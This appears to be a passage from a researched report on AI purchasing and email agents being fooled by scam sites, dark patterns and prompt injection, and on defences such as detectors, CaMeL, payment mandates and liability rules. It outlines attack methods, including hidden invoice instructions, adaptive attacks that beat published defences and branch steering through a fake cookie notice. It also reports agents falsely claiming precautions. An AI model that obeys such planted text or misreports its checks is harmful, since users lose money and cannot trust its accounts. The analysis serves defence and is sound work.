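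The experiment also gives direct evidence that resisting scams and resisting prompt injection are different abilities. When the scammer added commands, such as an order to ignore safety rules, the success rate rose from 18.1% to 68.8% against GPT-5.4 and from 16.9% to 42.5% against GPT-6, but fell from 35.0% to 15.6% against Claude Opus 4.6. The commands apparently alerted Opus to an attack it would otherwise have missed. A developer who tests only one of these abilities could therefore misjudge how safe an agent is.

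An agent that sells things can also lose money to customers who tell no obvious lies. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) put a modified version of Claude, called Claudius, in charge of a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. In the first phase, employees persuaded it to sell products, particularly tungsten cubes, at a substantial loss, and the shop lost money. Anthropic concluded that it would not hire Claudius to run a vending business, but expected better models and a better setup to fix most of its failings.

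The second phase replaced Claude 3.7 Sonnet with Claude Sonnet 4 and later 4.5, gave Claudius new tools, and added shops in New York and London. The Decoder reports that the business became profitable but that people could still manipulate Claudius, because agents without strict guidelines tend to be too friendly and lack business sense. Profit is a poor measure of resistance to manipulation, since a shop can earn enough from ordinary customers to cover a few bad deals. The employees who tricked Claudius did so partly for fun, and customers with more to gain might try harder.

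## Are automated systems easier to deceive than people?

The employees who got bargains out of Claudius might have got some from a human shopkeeper too. To compare people with machines, researchers have to give both the same test, which Wu and colleagues didn't do with their scam sites. Two research groups have done it with *dark patterns*, which are parts of a web page designed to steer users into choices they didn't intend to make, such as a pre-ticked box for express delivery. The shops that use them are usually real and the losses are usually small, so these studies are only indirect evidence about fraud.

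### The same web pages for people and agents

*DECEPTICON* (Cuvin, Zhu and Yang, 2025) tested six agents and 200 people on 700 tasks, 600 on websites built for the study and 100 on archived copies of real sites. A typical task was to buy flowers for under $30 from a shop that had already selected premium shipping, which is a dark pattern. Participants could always finish the task without falling for the dark pattern, and nobody told them that the sites contained any. When the researchers removed the patterns from the purpose-built sites, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks. The table shows how often each kind of pattern worked on the purpose-built sites.

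| Dark pattern | People | Most resistant agent | Least resistant agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra items or charges slipped into the order | 54.5% | 50.0% | 86.2% |
| Countdown timers and low-stock warnings | 22.7% | 50.0% | 87.5% |
| Misleading buttons or wording | 23.3% | 47.4% | 65.6% |
| Claims that a product is popular | 17.7% | 60.0% | 94.1% |
| Obstacles to the choice the user wants | 44.0% | 85.7% | 100% |
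| Unnecessary steps presented as compulsory | 33.8% | 45.5% | 72.2% |
| All patterns | 31.0% | 59.6% | 78.5% |

Guo, Wolfe and colleagues (2025), in *SusBench*, found no statistically significant difference between how often AI agents and people avoided dark patterns. They used a browser extension to add the patterns to 55 live websites, then gave shopping and booking tasks to five agents and 29 people. Of the 29 people, 25 thought the patterns came from the websites themselves. People avoided 67.5% of the patterns, and the agents avoided between 62.4% and 68.3%. Both had particular trouble with hidden information, preselected options and confusing wording. With so few people, the study could have missed real differences. For example, people avoided 44.1% of the preselected options, while no agent avoided more than 36.7%.

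In both studies, people fell for about a third of the dark patterns, but the results for agents differed. GPT-5 fell for 70.8% of the patterns on DECEPTICON's purpose-built sites but only 31.7% in SusBench. For popularity claims, the figures were 88.6% and 6.7%. The studies ran GPT-5 in different agent programs, which may explain part of the gap, but the difference in tasks probably matters more. In one SusBench example, a popularity claim promotes a free trial that the user never requested, and the agent only has to decline it. In some DECEPTICON tasks, the agent has to find the "best" product, so it may treat the seller's claims as evidence, as the agents in the mock shop did with badges.

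The SusBench participants were also young and well educated, with a median age of 25. Guo and colleagues cite earlier findings that older and less educated people are more susceptible, so an agent that only matches these participants might still do better than many of the people it shops for.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

Cuvin and colleagues concluded that more capable models are easier to manipulate. They tested four sizes of the same Qwen model, and the patterns' success rate rose from 43.8% with the smallest to 73.7% with the largest. It also rose from 38.5% to 71.2% when they let Gemini 2.5 Flash use up to 16,384 tokens for reasoning instead of 256.

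Part of this increase may reflect competence, because a model that fails before reaching the checkout can't buy the unwanted shipping. The smallest Qwen model completed 11.7% of its tasks, so in at least 44% of its runs it neither finished the task nor fell for the pattern. For the largest model, that share was at most 26%.

However, longer reasoning seemed to mislead Gemini in at least one case. Gemini had to buy the best air fryer, and a pop-up urged it to buy one of the two available fryers before it sold out. With little reasoning, Gemini dismissed the pop-up as ordinary marketing and bought the other fryer. With more reasoning, it closed the pop-up but later took it as a sign that the promoted fryer was worth buying.

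Other results don't fit the trend. GPT-5 resisted deception better than the older GPT-4o, and extra reasoning made little difference to o3. Neither study tested any model released in 2026, so they can't show whether newer agents now resist deception as well as people do.

### How often do people fall for phishing?

In *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025), Ho, Mirian and colleagues analyse a trial at UC San Diego Health in which more than 19,500 employees received one harmless imitation phishing email a month for eight months. Employees failed if they clicked the link. Of the ten emails used, some fooled only 1–2% of recipients and others around 30%, with a median of 10%.

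More than 56% of the employees clicked at least once. If everyone had a 10% chance of clicking each month, the expected share after eight months would be 1 − 0.9^8, or 57%. The real chances varied from email to email, but the result suggests that clicks were spread widely among the staff. Ho and colleagues also found that an employee who avoided one email was not much more likely to avoid the next.

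The 10% click rate among employees is not comparable to the 11% deception rate of the best agent in ScamWorld. A click is only the first step of a phishing attack, and some of the people who clicked would have stopped before typing a password, whereas ScamWorld counts only the harmful final action. Employees also passed if they never opened the email, while an agent in a benchmark starts on the scam page with an instruction to use it. Instructions affect how often agents fail, since every model in CredLeakBench leaked data less often when sorting mail than when told to sign in.

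People can do much worse in a different kind of test. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), 30 people each sorted 146 emails into phishing and legitimate mail. They knew they were looking for phishing, but they missed 25.3% of it and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate mail. The ScamWorld agents did better when asked to judge websites, but every scam site showed some sign of fraud, and the emails may have been harder to judge.

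### What each does better

An agent doesn't get tired, so it can read its thousandth page as carefully as its first. Several participants in SusBench said they dismissed pop-ups by reflex or with barely a glance. A company can also test a model on hundreds of scams before letting it handle money, and give every copy the same checks.

Agents' behaviour is also easier to change than people's. Adding a one-sentence warning to the user's request cut the deception rate in ScamWorld by 24 percentage points. At the hospital, training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%, and over half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds. *Phishing in Organizations* (2021) found that voluntary training didn't help employees recognise later phishing and may have made them more susceptible. This comparison is somewhat unfair to people, because the agents got their warning with the task. People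 might also do better if someone reminded them just before they opened a suspicious email.

Agents don't always use these advantages. Those that fell for ScamWorld's sites typically took the harmful final action only two actions after the main sign of fraud appeared. Test results also apply only to the setup tested. According to *The System Prompt Is the Attack Surface* (2026), people fall for about 9% to 20% of simulated phishing, while an email agent's failure rate can exceed 97% under some operator instructions. The 97% figure is a worst case, because the researchers searched for instructions that cause such failures, but a company that rewrites an agent's instructions after testing it can't rely on the old results.

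People have the advantage of knowing things that aren't in the message. An accounts clerk may know that a supplier always invoices at the end of the month, or that the manager supposedly asking for an urgent payment is on a plane. A clerk with doubts can ask a colleague or phone the supplier. An agent could check in similar ways if it had the tools, but in the message-scam experiments of He and colleagues, agents checked only about one in seven of the claims they could have. People also learn from experience, which an agent with no memory of past tasks can't do. One participant in SusBench had become more careful about preselected options over time.

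### Repeated attempts

A low error rate gives little protection against repeated attempts. The refund forger with a 1% chance per claim would probably succeed within 100 tries. An agent that falls for 11% of scam sites has a 44% chance (1 − 0.89^5) of falling for at least one if it visits five, and at 35%, the highest rate in ScamWorld, the chance is 88%. The same calculation applies to people, but an agent that works all day for many users will meet more scams.

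This calculation is a reasonable guide if the agent encounters different scams at random. It overstates the risk if a scammer keeps showing the agent the same page, because the agent will often give the same answer each time, and understates the risk if the scammer learns from each refusal and improves the page.

### When several checks share a weakness

If three checks each miss 10% of scams and their errors are independent, only 0.1% of scams get past all three. If all three miss the same scams, 10% get past, the same as with one check.

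Even a partial overlap removes most of the benefit. Suppose 5% of scams exploit a weakness that all three checks share, and the checks err independently on the rest. Each check then misses about 5.3% of the remaining scams, and together they miss

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.053³ ≈ 0.0501

or about 5%. A fourth check with the same weakness would hardly change this figure. The company would do better to add a check that uses different evidence, such as a phone call to the supplier.

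Checks are likely to share a weakness when they use the same model, learned from the same data or examine the same forged photograph. *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (2026) measured this for copies of one model answering forecasting questions. The correlation between their errors, ρ, was about 0.68 on a scale where 0 means no correlation and 1 means the copies always fail together. The number of independent forecasters that *n* copies are worth is

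*n* / [1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]

so ten copies are worth 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.68), or about 1.4. A market of ten such agents was right 67.6% of the time, slightly less than a single agent at 70.2%.

Using models from different companies may not help much. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. Some correlation would occur even between unrelated models, because when an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction.

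The six agents in ScamWorld, each using a different company's model, also tended to be fooled by the same sites. Of the 363 sites, 186 fooled none of the agents and 13 fooled all six. If the agents had failed independently at their measured rates, about 80 sites would have fooled none of them, and probably no site would have fooled all six.

If the same scam page fools several models, that doesn't prove they have a common flaw. Jo (2026) points out in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that two models will agree more often than chance predicts if both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. The reason matters to the defender, though not much to the scammer, who only needs a page that works on everyone. If the page is simply hard to judge, it would probably fool a replacement model too, and perhaps a person.

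### One model for millions of users

*Algorithmic monoculture* is the use of one model by many decision-makers. Kleinberg and Raghavan formalised the idea in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (2021). As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can seem like the best choice to each decision-maker individually but make them all fail on the same cases. Society can then be worse off than if everyone had used their own, less accurate judgement. For instance, if every employer screens applicants with the same software, someone it wrongly rejects cannot get a job with any of them.

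Algorithmic monoculture, in which many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm, may do limited harm when nobody is attacking the system. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) proves a limit on the loss in one model of a hiring market and concludes that monoculture "seems to not pose a grave risk" to overall welfare in that model.

Monoculture, the use of many copies of one system, is more dangerous when an attacker can test scams on a copy first. Suppose a company has 1,000 clerks and each falls for a different 10% of scams. A scam sent to all of them fools about 100. If the company replaces them with 1,000 copies of an agent that also falls for 10% of scams, and the copies all behave alike, each scam fools either all of them or none. A scammer who picks scams at random still fools 100 on average. But a scammer who subscribes to the same agent can test scams in private until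 one works, which takes about ten tries on average, and then use it to fool all 1,000. Testing scams on the clerks would be riskier, since any of them might report an attempt.

In practice, copies of an agent don't behave exactly alike, because users word their requests differently and the models' outputs are partly random. The hospital email that fooled about 30% of its recipients shows that human clerks aren't fully independent either. But a scammer may be able to practise on a different agent, since attacks on one model often transfer to another.

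Using many copies of the same model also makes repairs easier. Once a developer learns which scam works, it can correct the model or its instructions and protect every copy at once. A company with 1,000 clerks would have to warn all of them, and some might forget. Large email providers used the same kind of central control to block a spam campaign for all their users.

Whether this makes up for the extra risk depends on how soon the developer learns of the attack and how well the correction works. A scam that takes $3 from each victim may go unreported for a long time. A correction may stop only the known trick, as KataGo's developers discovered when new opponents beat their improved program. A company could instead use several models that fail on different scams. *Monoculture Robust Learning* cites research showing that, for many tasks, equally accurate models give different answers in individual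 cases, so this variety need not reduce accuracy. However, the company would have to test and correct each model separately.

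## What protects an agent that must act on untrusted information?

A developer who corrects an agent after each new scam is always responding to an attack that has already worked. Other defences limit the damage in advance. Developers can train the model to resist planted instructions, or build software around it that restricts what it can do. Payment companies can put conditions on payments. The law also matters because it affects who bears the loss, and whoever bears it has the most reason to prevent it.

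### Training the model and screening what it reads

A one-sentence warning in the user's request is the easiest defence to add. Developers can also train a model to rank instructions by their source. They give it examples in which a document contains an order that conflicts with the user's request, and reward it for following the user. The result depends on how good the practice attacks are, as with adversarial training for image classifiers. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an automated attacker that the company trained to find weaknesses in its browser agent before criminals do.

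Some models now resist well-known attacks without any extra protection. In *AutoDojo*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2026) found that AgentDojo's main attack succeeded against Claude Haiku 4.5 only 0.3% of the time. But training a model to resist attacks can make it less useful. *PromptArmor* (2025) left one such training method, SecAlign, out of its comparison because the trained models followed instructions poorly and did badly on AgentDojo even without an attack.

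A developer can instead add a detector, a separate program that reads web pages and emails before the agent does and removes or blocks anything that looks like a planted instruction. PromptArmor uses an ordinary language model as the detector. With GPT-4.1, it reduced the success rate of AgentDojo's standard attacks from 54.53% to 0.00%. Other detectors cause the agent to fail at more of its tasks. Ma and colleagues found that two of them, PIGuard and ProtectAI, cut the number of tasks an agent completed by a quarter to a half on every model, because they also removed text the agent needed.

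### What happened when the attackers adapted

Most of these success rates come from fixed attacks that the defence's designers could study. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) retested twelve published defences with attacks adapted to each one. Some protect against prompt injection, and others against users who try to get forbidden answers from a model. The original evaluations reported attack success rates near zero for most of the twelve, but the adapted attacks beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

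AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time against a model trained with a later version of SecAlign, but attacks adapted to the defence succeeded 96% of the time. Adapting the attacks also raised their success rate from as low as 1% to above 95% against two other defences, one that marks outside text and one that repeats the user's request after it. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and combining several detectors didn't solve the problem. On a selected set of cases, an automated attack succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in every case.

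Nasr and colleagues deliberately gave their attackers a lot of computing power and feedback, so their results are for a very capable opponent. Ma and colleagues tested a weaker attacker, who sees only whether an attack worked and gets a few rounds to improve it. The table shows how often attacks succeeded. The first two columns of results are for GPT-4o mini, and the last comes from a separate test with its own conditions.

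| Defence | Fixed attack | Adapted attack, Ma and colleagues | Adapted attack, Nasr and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard (detector) | 0.0% | 28.0% | 71% |
| ProtectAI (detector) | 7.2% | 15.4% | Over 90% |
| DataFilter (removes planted text) | 12.6% | 33.4% | Not tested |
| DRIFT (restricts the agent's actions) | 2.6% | 6.4% | Not tested |

Ma and colleagues' adapted attack succeeded 52.4% of the time with no defence, so even the failed detectors stopped some attacks. Nasr and colleagues also think detectors are worth having against unskilled attackers.

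The user's wording also matters. Ma and colleagues compared requests that state everything ("change my address to 1234 Maple Street"), requests that leave a detail to a document ("pay the bill in this file") and requests that leave the action itself to a document ("do everything on my to-do list at this address"). Against an undefended GPT-4o mini, the fixed attack succeeded 87.5% of the time when the request left the action open, and at most 63.9% of the time for the other two kinds. Against PIGuard, the adapted attack succeeded on 54.2% of open requests and 17.3% of fully specified ones. When the user asks the agent to do whatever a list says, an attacker can add an item to the list. The item need not look like an instruction aimed at an AI system, so a detector has nothing unusual to find.

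### CaMeL fixes the plan before the agent reads anything

Some developers assume that planted text will sometimes deceive the model, so they restrict what a deceived model can do. The best-known design is CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It uses two language models and an ordinary software interpreter. Willison (2025) explains it in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* with the example of a user who asks an agent to find Bob's address in their last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting.

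1. The first model, the planner, sees the user's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the last email, extracts an address from it and sends the reminder to that address.
2. The interpreter runs the program. It fetches the email and gives the text to the second model, the reader, which has no tools. The reader has to return an email address.
3. The interpreter stores the address with a tag that records where it came from. Anything the program derives from the address gets the same tag.
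4. Before it sends the reminder, the interpreter checks a rule that someone wrote in advance, such as "send mail only to trusted addresses". If Bob's address is on the user's list, the reminder goes out. If it isn't, the interpreter can ask the user.

If the email also contains an order to forward the user's whole inbox to a stranger, the reader may try to follow it but can't send anything. The order never reaches the planner. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, so the interpreter won't forward it.

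The reader model can still return the stranger's address instead of Bob's. Willison's 2023 design, which separated the two models, would then have sent the reminder to the stranger. CaMeL's tags and rules prevent this. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes the rules as ordinary Python functions that run before each tool call, so an attacker can't get around them with persuasive wording.

### What CaMeL costs

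Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues report that CaMeL completed 77% of AgentDojo's tasks, compared with 84% for an agent without protection. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) considers this a much better trade-off than training or warnings offer, since CaMeL stopped nearly all of the benchmark's attacks. Ma and colleagues were less positive after testing it. They found it the most effective of ten defences overall, but it caused the largest drop in completed tasks on four of their five models. They used mostly small, cheap models, which may be worse at writing a correct program without seeing the data.

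CaMeL's planner has to write code for tool output it will never see, whereas an ordinary agent can look at the output and work out its format. According to *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), developers therefore have to describe every tool's output in advance, which the paper calls a modest, one-time job. Writing the rules and keeping them up to date takes continuing work, which CaMeL's designers list among its main limitations.

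CaMeL is hardest to use when the agent can't know its next step until it has seen new information. A planner can't write a program for "do everything on my to-do list" without reading the list. Web pages and desktop programs pose a similar problem, because buttons move and unexpected windows appear. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the planner write a long program with alternatives for these surprises. The average plan contained about 41 tool calls and 40 branches, compared with five tool calls and four branches in AgentDojo. On a test of everyday computer tasks, the protected agents kept at most 57% of the performance of leading models.

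Even then, attackers could influence which branch the agent took, which Foerster and colleagues call *branch steering*. In one attack, an advertisement imitated a cookie notice. The plan included a step to close such notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and landed on the attacker's site. CaMeL's rules are little help here because the tool call is only a click at some position on the screen, and the position doesn't show whether the click is safe.

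Progent is one of the less restrictive designs. It limits which tools an agent may call and with what values, but lets the agent read information as it works. In the tests by Ma and colleagues, Progent reduced task completion by at most 7 percentage points, and the adapted attack succeeded 7.7% of the time on GPT-4o mini.

### A fake shop that fits the plan

Suppose the user asks a CaMeL agent to find a television for under $500 and buy it. The planner writes a program that searches the web, has the reader pick the best offer, checks that the price is below $500 and pays. One of the search results is a fake shop with a $450 television. The reader picks it, the price passes the check, and the interpreter pays, all without anyone planting an instruction or changing the plan.

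A rule that lets an agent pay only shops on a trusted list would prevent payments to scam shops, but it would also block honest shops that aren't on the list. If the agent instead asks the user about each unlisted shop, the user has to judge the shop, which is the work they wanted the agent to do.

Qu and colleagues distinguish four things an agent needs to get right. It must take instructions only from the user, send data only where it is allowed to go, use tools that do what they claim to do, and make sound judgements about what it reads. They credit CaMeL with fully guaranteeing the first two and give it no credit for the others. Their formal condition for judgement is

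*J*(*q*, *d* + δ) = *J*(*q*, *d*)

where *J* is the agent's decision, *q* the user's request, *d* the material the agent reads and δ any added text that doesn't change the right answer. A review agent meets the condition if praise inserted into a paper doesn't affect its verdict. The condition isn't enough to stop fraud, though. An agent that bought from every shop it saw would satisfy the equation perfectly, because no added text would ever change its decision.

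### Limits on the payment

Payment controls can reduce the loss even when the agent has misjudged the shop. The simplest is a spending cap, which the payment software should enforce so that a scammer can't persuade the agent to ignore it. A cap on each payment isn't enough, because 50 small scams could still take $1,000 under a $20 limit, and the $3 licence fee that one site asked agents to pay would fall under almost any cap. A monthly cap limits the loss each month, but it also blocks legitimate purchases once the agent reaches it.

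A list of approved payees can stop fraud that a spending cap misses. RUSI's *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a commentary from a British security think tank, describes a hypothetical small business whose agent pays routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions for the agent to use new bank details. The payment is within the cap, but a list of suppliers and their verified account numbers would stop it. The list must include account numbers because the fraudster uses a real supplier's name. This works well for a business that pays the same 30 suppliers every month, but badly for a shopper who wants the cheapest television, because the seller may not be on the list.

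When a supplier says it has changed banks, the business can check through a second channel, such as by calling the phone number it already has on file. The number on the invoice is not a safe alternative, because a fraudster may have written the invoice. Someone who controls the email would then also have to control the phone line or deceive whoever answers it. The call takes a few minutes, so it makes sense for new account details but not for every payment.

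Software can also check the data an agent sends out and block a password or card number from going to a site that has no reason to receive it. Users can also keep secrets away from the agent. Fortune (2025) reports that ChatGPT Atlas has a "logged out mode", in which the agent can't use the user's accounts. Neither measure helps with a fake checkout page, where the user expects the agent to enter a card number. A one-time payment code is safer there, because the shop can't use it again.

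### Signed purchase mandates

Banks and shops also need to know whether a customer really authorised an agent's purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, answers this with *mandates*, which are digitally signed records of what the customer approved. Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Mandate*, describe how it works when the customer is present:

1. The agent fills a basket, and the shop signs a record of the goods and the price.
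2. The software computes a *hash* of that record, a short code that changes if anyone alters the record. It puts the hash in two mandates, one for the purchase and one for the payment.
3. A screen that no language model controls shows the customer the details. If the customer agrees, the software signs both mandates.
4. A payment provider checks the payment mandate and issues a code for that purchase only. The shop checks the purchase mandate against the record it signed, then takes the payment.

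If someone raises the price after the customer has agreed, the hash no longer matches and the payment fails. Version 0.2 of the protocol, released in April 2026, also covers purchases made while the customer is away. The customer signs an open mandate in advance that sets limits, such as a maximum price, and the agent later signs the specific purchase with its own key. The shop and the payment provider are supposed to check that the purchase is within the limits.

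The signatures protect a purchase only once the customer or agent has signed it. A fake shop can sign an accurate record of a television it will never send, and every later check will succeed. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026) makes the same point about the protocol's original version, which guaranteed what the agent would carry out but did not constrain how it decided. Aviv and colleagues listed 48 threats to version 0.2 and rated eight as high risk in at least one type of installation. They demonstrated all eight on a system they had built, because no complete public one was available to test. It is therefore too early to say how much fraud the protocol prevents.

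Customers also can't assume that every company will enforce the limits they set. *Protocol-Level Attacks on Agentic Commerce Platforms* (2026) reports that the version 0.2 specification leaves restrictions on the payee unenforced. If a customer signs a mandate that names three approved shops, a payment to a fourth might still go through unless the companies involved add their own check.

### Asking a person

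Many systems ask the user to approve important actions. Atlas, for instance, has a "Watch Mode" meant to keep users aware and in control while the agent works on sensitive sites. Approval can catch frauds that no rule anticipates, because the user may know that they never ordered from the supplier requesting payment.

However, people who get too many requests may start approving them without reading. CaMeL's designers warn about this fatigue, and Willison adds that even Troy Hunt, a well-known security researcher, fell for a phishing email when he was jet-lagged. Neither the warning nor the anecdote shows how quickly people stop paying attention to an agent's requests. SusBench provides somewhat better evidence, because some participants dismissed pop-ups by reflex, though pop-ups matter less than payments.

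A rough calculation shows why the number of approval requests matters. Suppose an agent makes 20 payments a day and one in 1,000 is fraudulent. A user who has to review every payment will see, on average, one fraud every 50 days, among 1,000 requests. If only 5% of payments go to new payees and all the frauds are among them, the user can review just those payments. That would mean one request a day, with one in 50 fraudulent.

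The request should also show facts that the agent can't alter, such as the payee's registered name and account number. A deceived agent will describe the payment as it understands it, and some agents in the message-scam experiments falsely claimed to have taken precautions. AP2 deals with this by assuming that no language model runs the approval screen.

### The refund desk with these controls

The refund desk can use most of these defences because every claim follows the same steps. The retailer writes the plan once. The software gets the order number from the email, looks up the order, and uses a reader model to check whether the photograph shows damage. It then refunds the price listed in the retailer's own records to the card used for the order. Writing "refund $5,000 to this account" in a claim has no effect, because the software takes neither the amount nor the account from the claim.

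Before paying a refund, the retailer can confirm the claim through a second channel by messaging the phone number on the customer's account. This makes it harder to claim under someone else's name. An annual limit on refunds for each account and delivery address would slow down a forger who repeats a successful claim, though an organised ring could spread its claims over many addresses.

None of this stops a forger who did buy sheets and sends a convincing fake picture of a tear. The reader reports damage, and the plan calls for a refund. To catch this forger, the retailer might ask for the sheets back.

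Suppose a return costs $10 in postage and handling and always reveals the truth. In the original example, paying a fraudulent claim cost $50 and refusing an honest one cost $200. If *p* is the probability of fraud, the expected losses are

pay: 50*p*  refuse: 200(1 − *p*)  inspect: 10

Inspection is the cheapest choice when *p* is between 20% and 95%. If the retailer had no way to inspect the goods, it should have paid the claim that its software rated 75% likely to be fraudulent. Inspection would require the forger to send in the sheets, which are undamaged. Honest customers may dislike returning things, which would raise the cost of inspection and narrow the range of *p* in which it is the cheapest choice.

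Inspecting a claim also gives the retailer a reliable label for training its next fraud score. The retailer should leave paid claims it hasn't inspected unlabelled instead of recording them as honest.

### Who bears the loss?

If the controls fail and an agent pays a fraudster, it may be unclear who has to cover the loss. In the RUSI commentary, Arzu Abbasova uses the invoice example to show a gap in British rules. One of the two main ways to get the money back is a refund from the bank, which banks must give for *unauthorised* payments, meaning those the customer didn't consent to. But customers can consent in advance, and the business had told its agent to pay invoices, so the bank could argue that the business had authorised this payment. The business could reply that it never consented to payments made on a fraudster's instructions.

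Since October 2024, British banks have also had to reimburse consumers, charities and very small businesses who are tricked into sending a bank transfer. The rules define such a scam as one in which a fraudster manipulates, deceives or persuades "a consumer". They don't address cases where the fraudster deceives only the consumer's software. The business might therefore be denied a refund under the first rule because the payment was authorised, and under this one because no person was deceived.

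How an agent pays can matter more than how the fraud worked. A British customer who uses a credit card to buy a television costing more than £100 and no more than £30,000 can usually claim from the card company if it never arrives. American credit card customers can dispute a charge for goods that weren't delivered. Neither protection depends on whether a person or an agent was deceived. ConsumerAffairs' *Two banks warn AI shopping bots can be used by scammers* repeats the US Federal Trade Commission's advice to pay by credit card, and suggests keeping a copy of the agent's instructions in case of a dispute.

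In the United States, Regulation E protects customers against unauthorised debit card payments and bank transfers. If a customer gives someone else their card or login, that person's transfers generally count as authorised until the customer tells the bank to stop them. The rule was written for people, and it isn't clear how it applies to software. A customer probably has a stronger case if a criminal made the transfer using a password the agent gave to a phishing site. The United States has no general rule like Britain's for people tricked into making a transfer themselves.

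EU law also requires banks to refund unauthorised payments, and the same question arises about what the customer authorised. In November 2025, EU lawmakers provisionally agreed on new rules that would also refund customers deceived by someone posing as their bank. The new refund wouldn't obviously cover an agent's payment to a fake shop, because the shop isn't posing as the customer's bank.

On 22 September 2026, ASB Bank, Bank of America, Capital One, Commonwealth Bank of Australia, ING and NatWest published joint principles for purchases by AI agents. *Banks Say Consumers Unsure AI Agents Are on Their Side* (PYMNTS, 2026) reports that the banks warned of more fraud and disputes, and of an "unclear and inefficient allocation of liability". They also worry that agents will choose payment methods with weaker protection. *AI shopping bots raise scam, fraud and data-privacy risks, banks warn*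 (The Straits Times) reports that they want companies to disclose when an agent is involved in a purchase. The banks have a financial interest in these issues because they may have to cover some of the losses and would lose business if agents stopped using their cards.

An agent's developer can improve the model for all its users, the bank can see when many customers suddenly pay the same new account, and the user can set a sensible limit. Developers and banks have less reason to act if users bear every loss. Making banks bear every loss may lead them to block agents, and gives users less reason to be careful. Britain already splits the cost of reimbursing transfer scams between the sending and receiving banks, but an agent's developer pays nothing under that scheme.

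### Can the problem be solved?

Gizmodo quotes OpenAI as saying that prompt injection, like scams, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", but that finding and fixing attacks quickly can keep reducing the real risk. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre also doubts that a full solution is possible, and advises organisations to manage the remaining risk through how they design, build and operate a system, according to The Record.

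Willison is more hopeful about design. He objects to defences that add another AI model, because even if a detector stops 99% of attacks, attackers can look for the 1% it misses. The results of Nasr and colleagues support this objection. He called CaMeL the first defence he had seen that claimed strong guarantees, and he hopes that good default rules and a clear interface will make it practical. CaMeL's designers are more cautious and state in their paper that prompt injection is not fully solved.

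OpenAI and the National Cyber Security Centre doubt that anyone can make a model always recognise a planted instruction, but CaMeL doesn't depend on the model recognising one, so these positions conflict less than they seem to. CaMeL's guarantee covers which actions the agent can take and where data can go, provided that someone has written the right rules. These restrictions make the agent less flexible. The Record also mentions a proposed solution whose author admitted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

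A retailer can accept that trade-off at a refund desk, where the steps rarely change. It is harder to accept for an agent that shops on the open web, because much of the agent's value comes from finding unfamiliar sellers. No one has offered a comparable guarantee that an agent will recognise a dishonest seller, and people can't guarantee that they will recognise one either.
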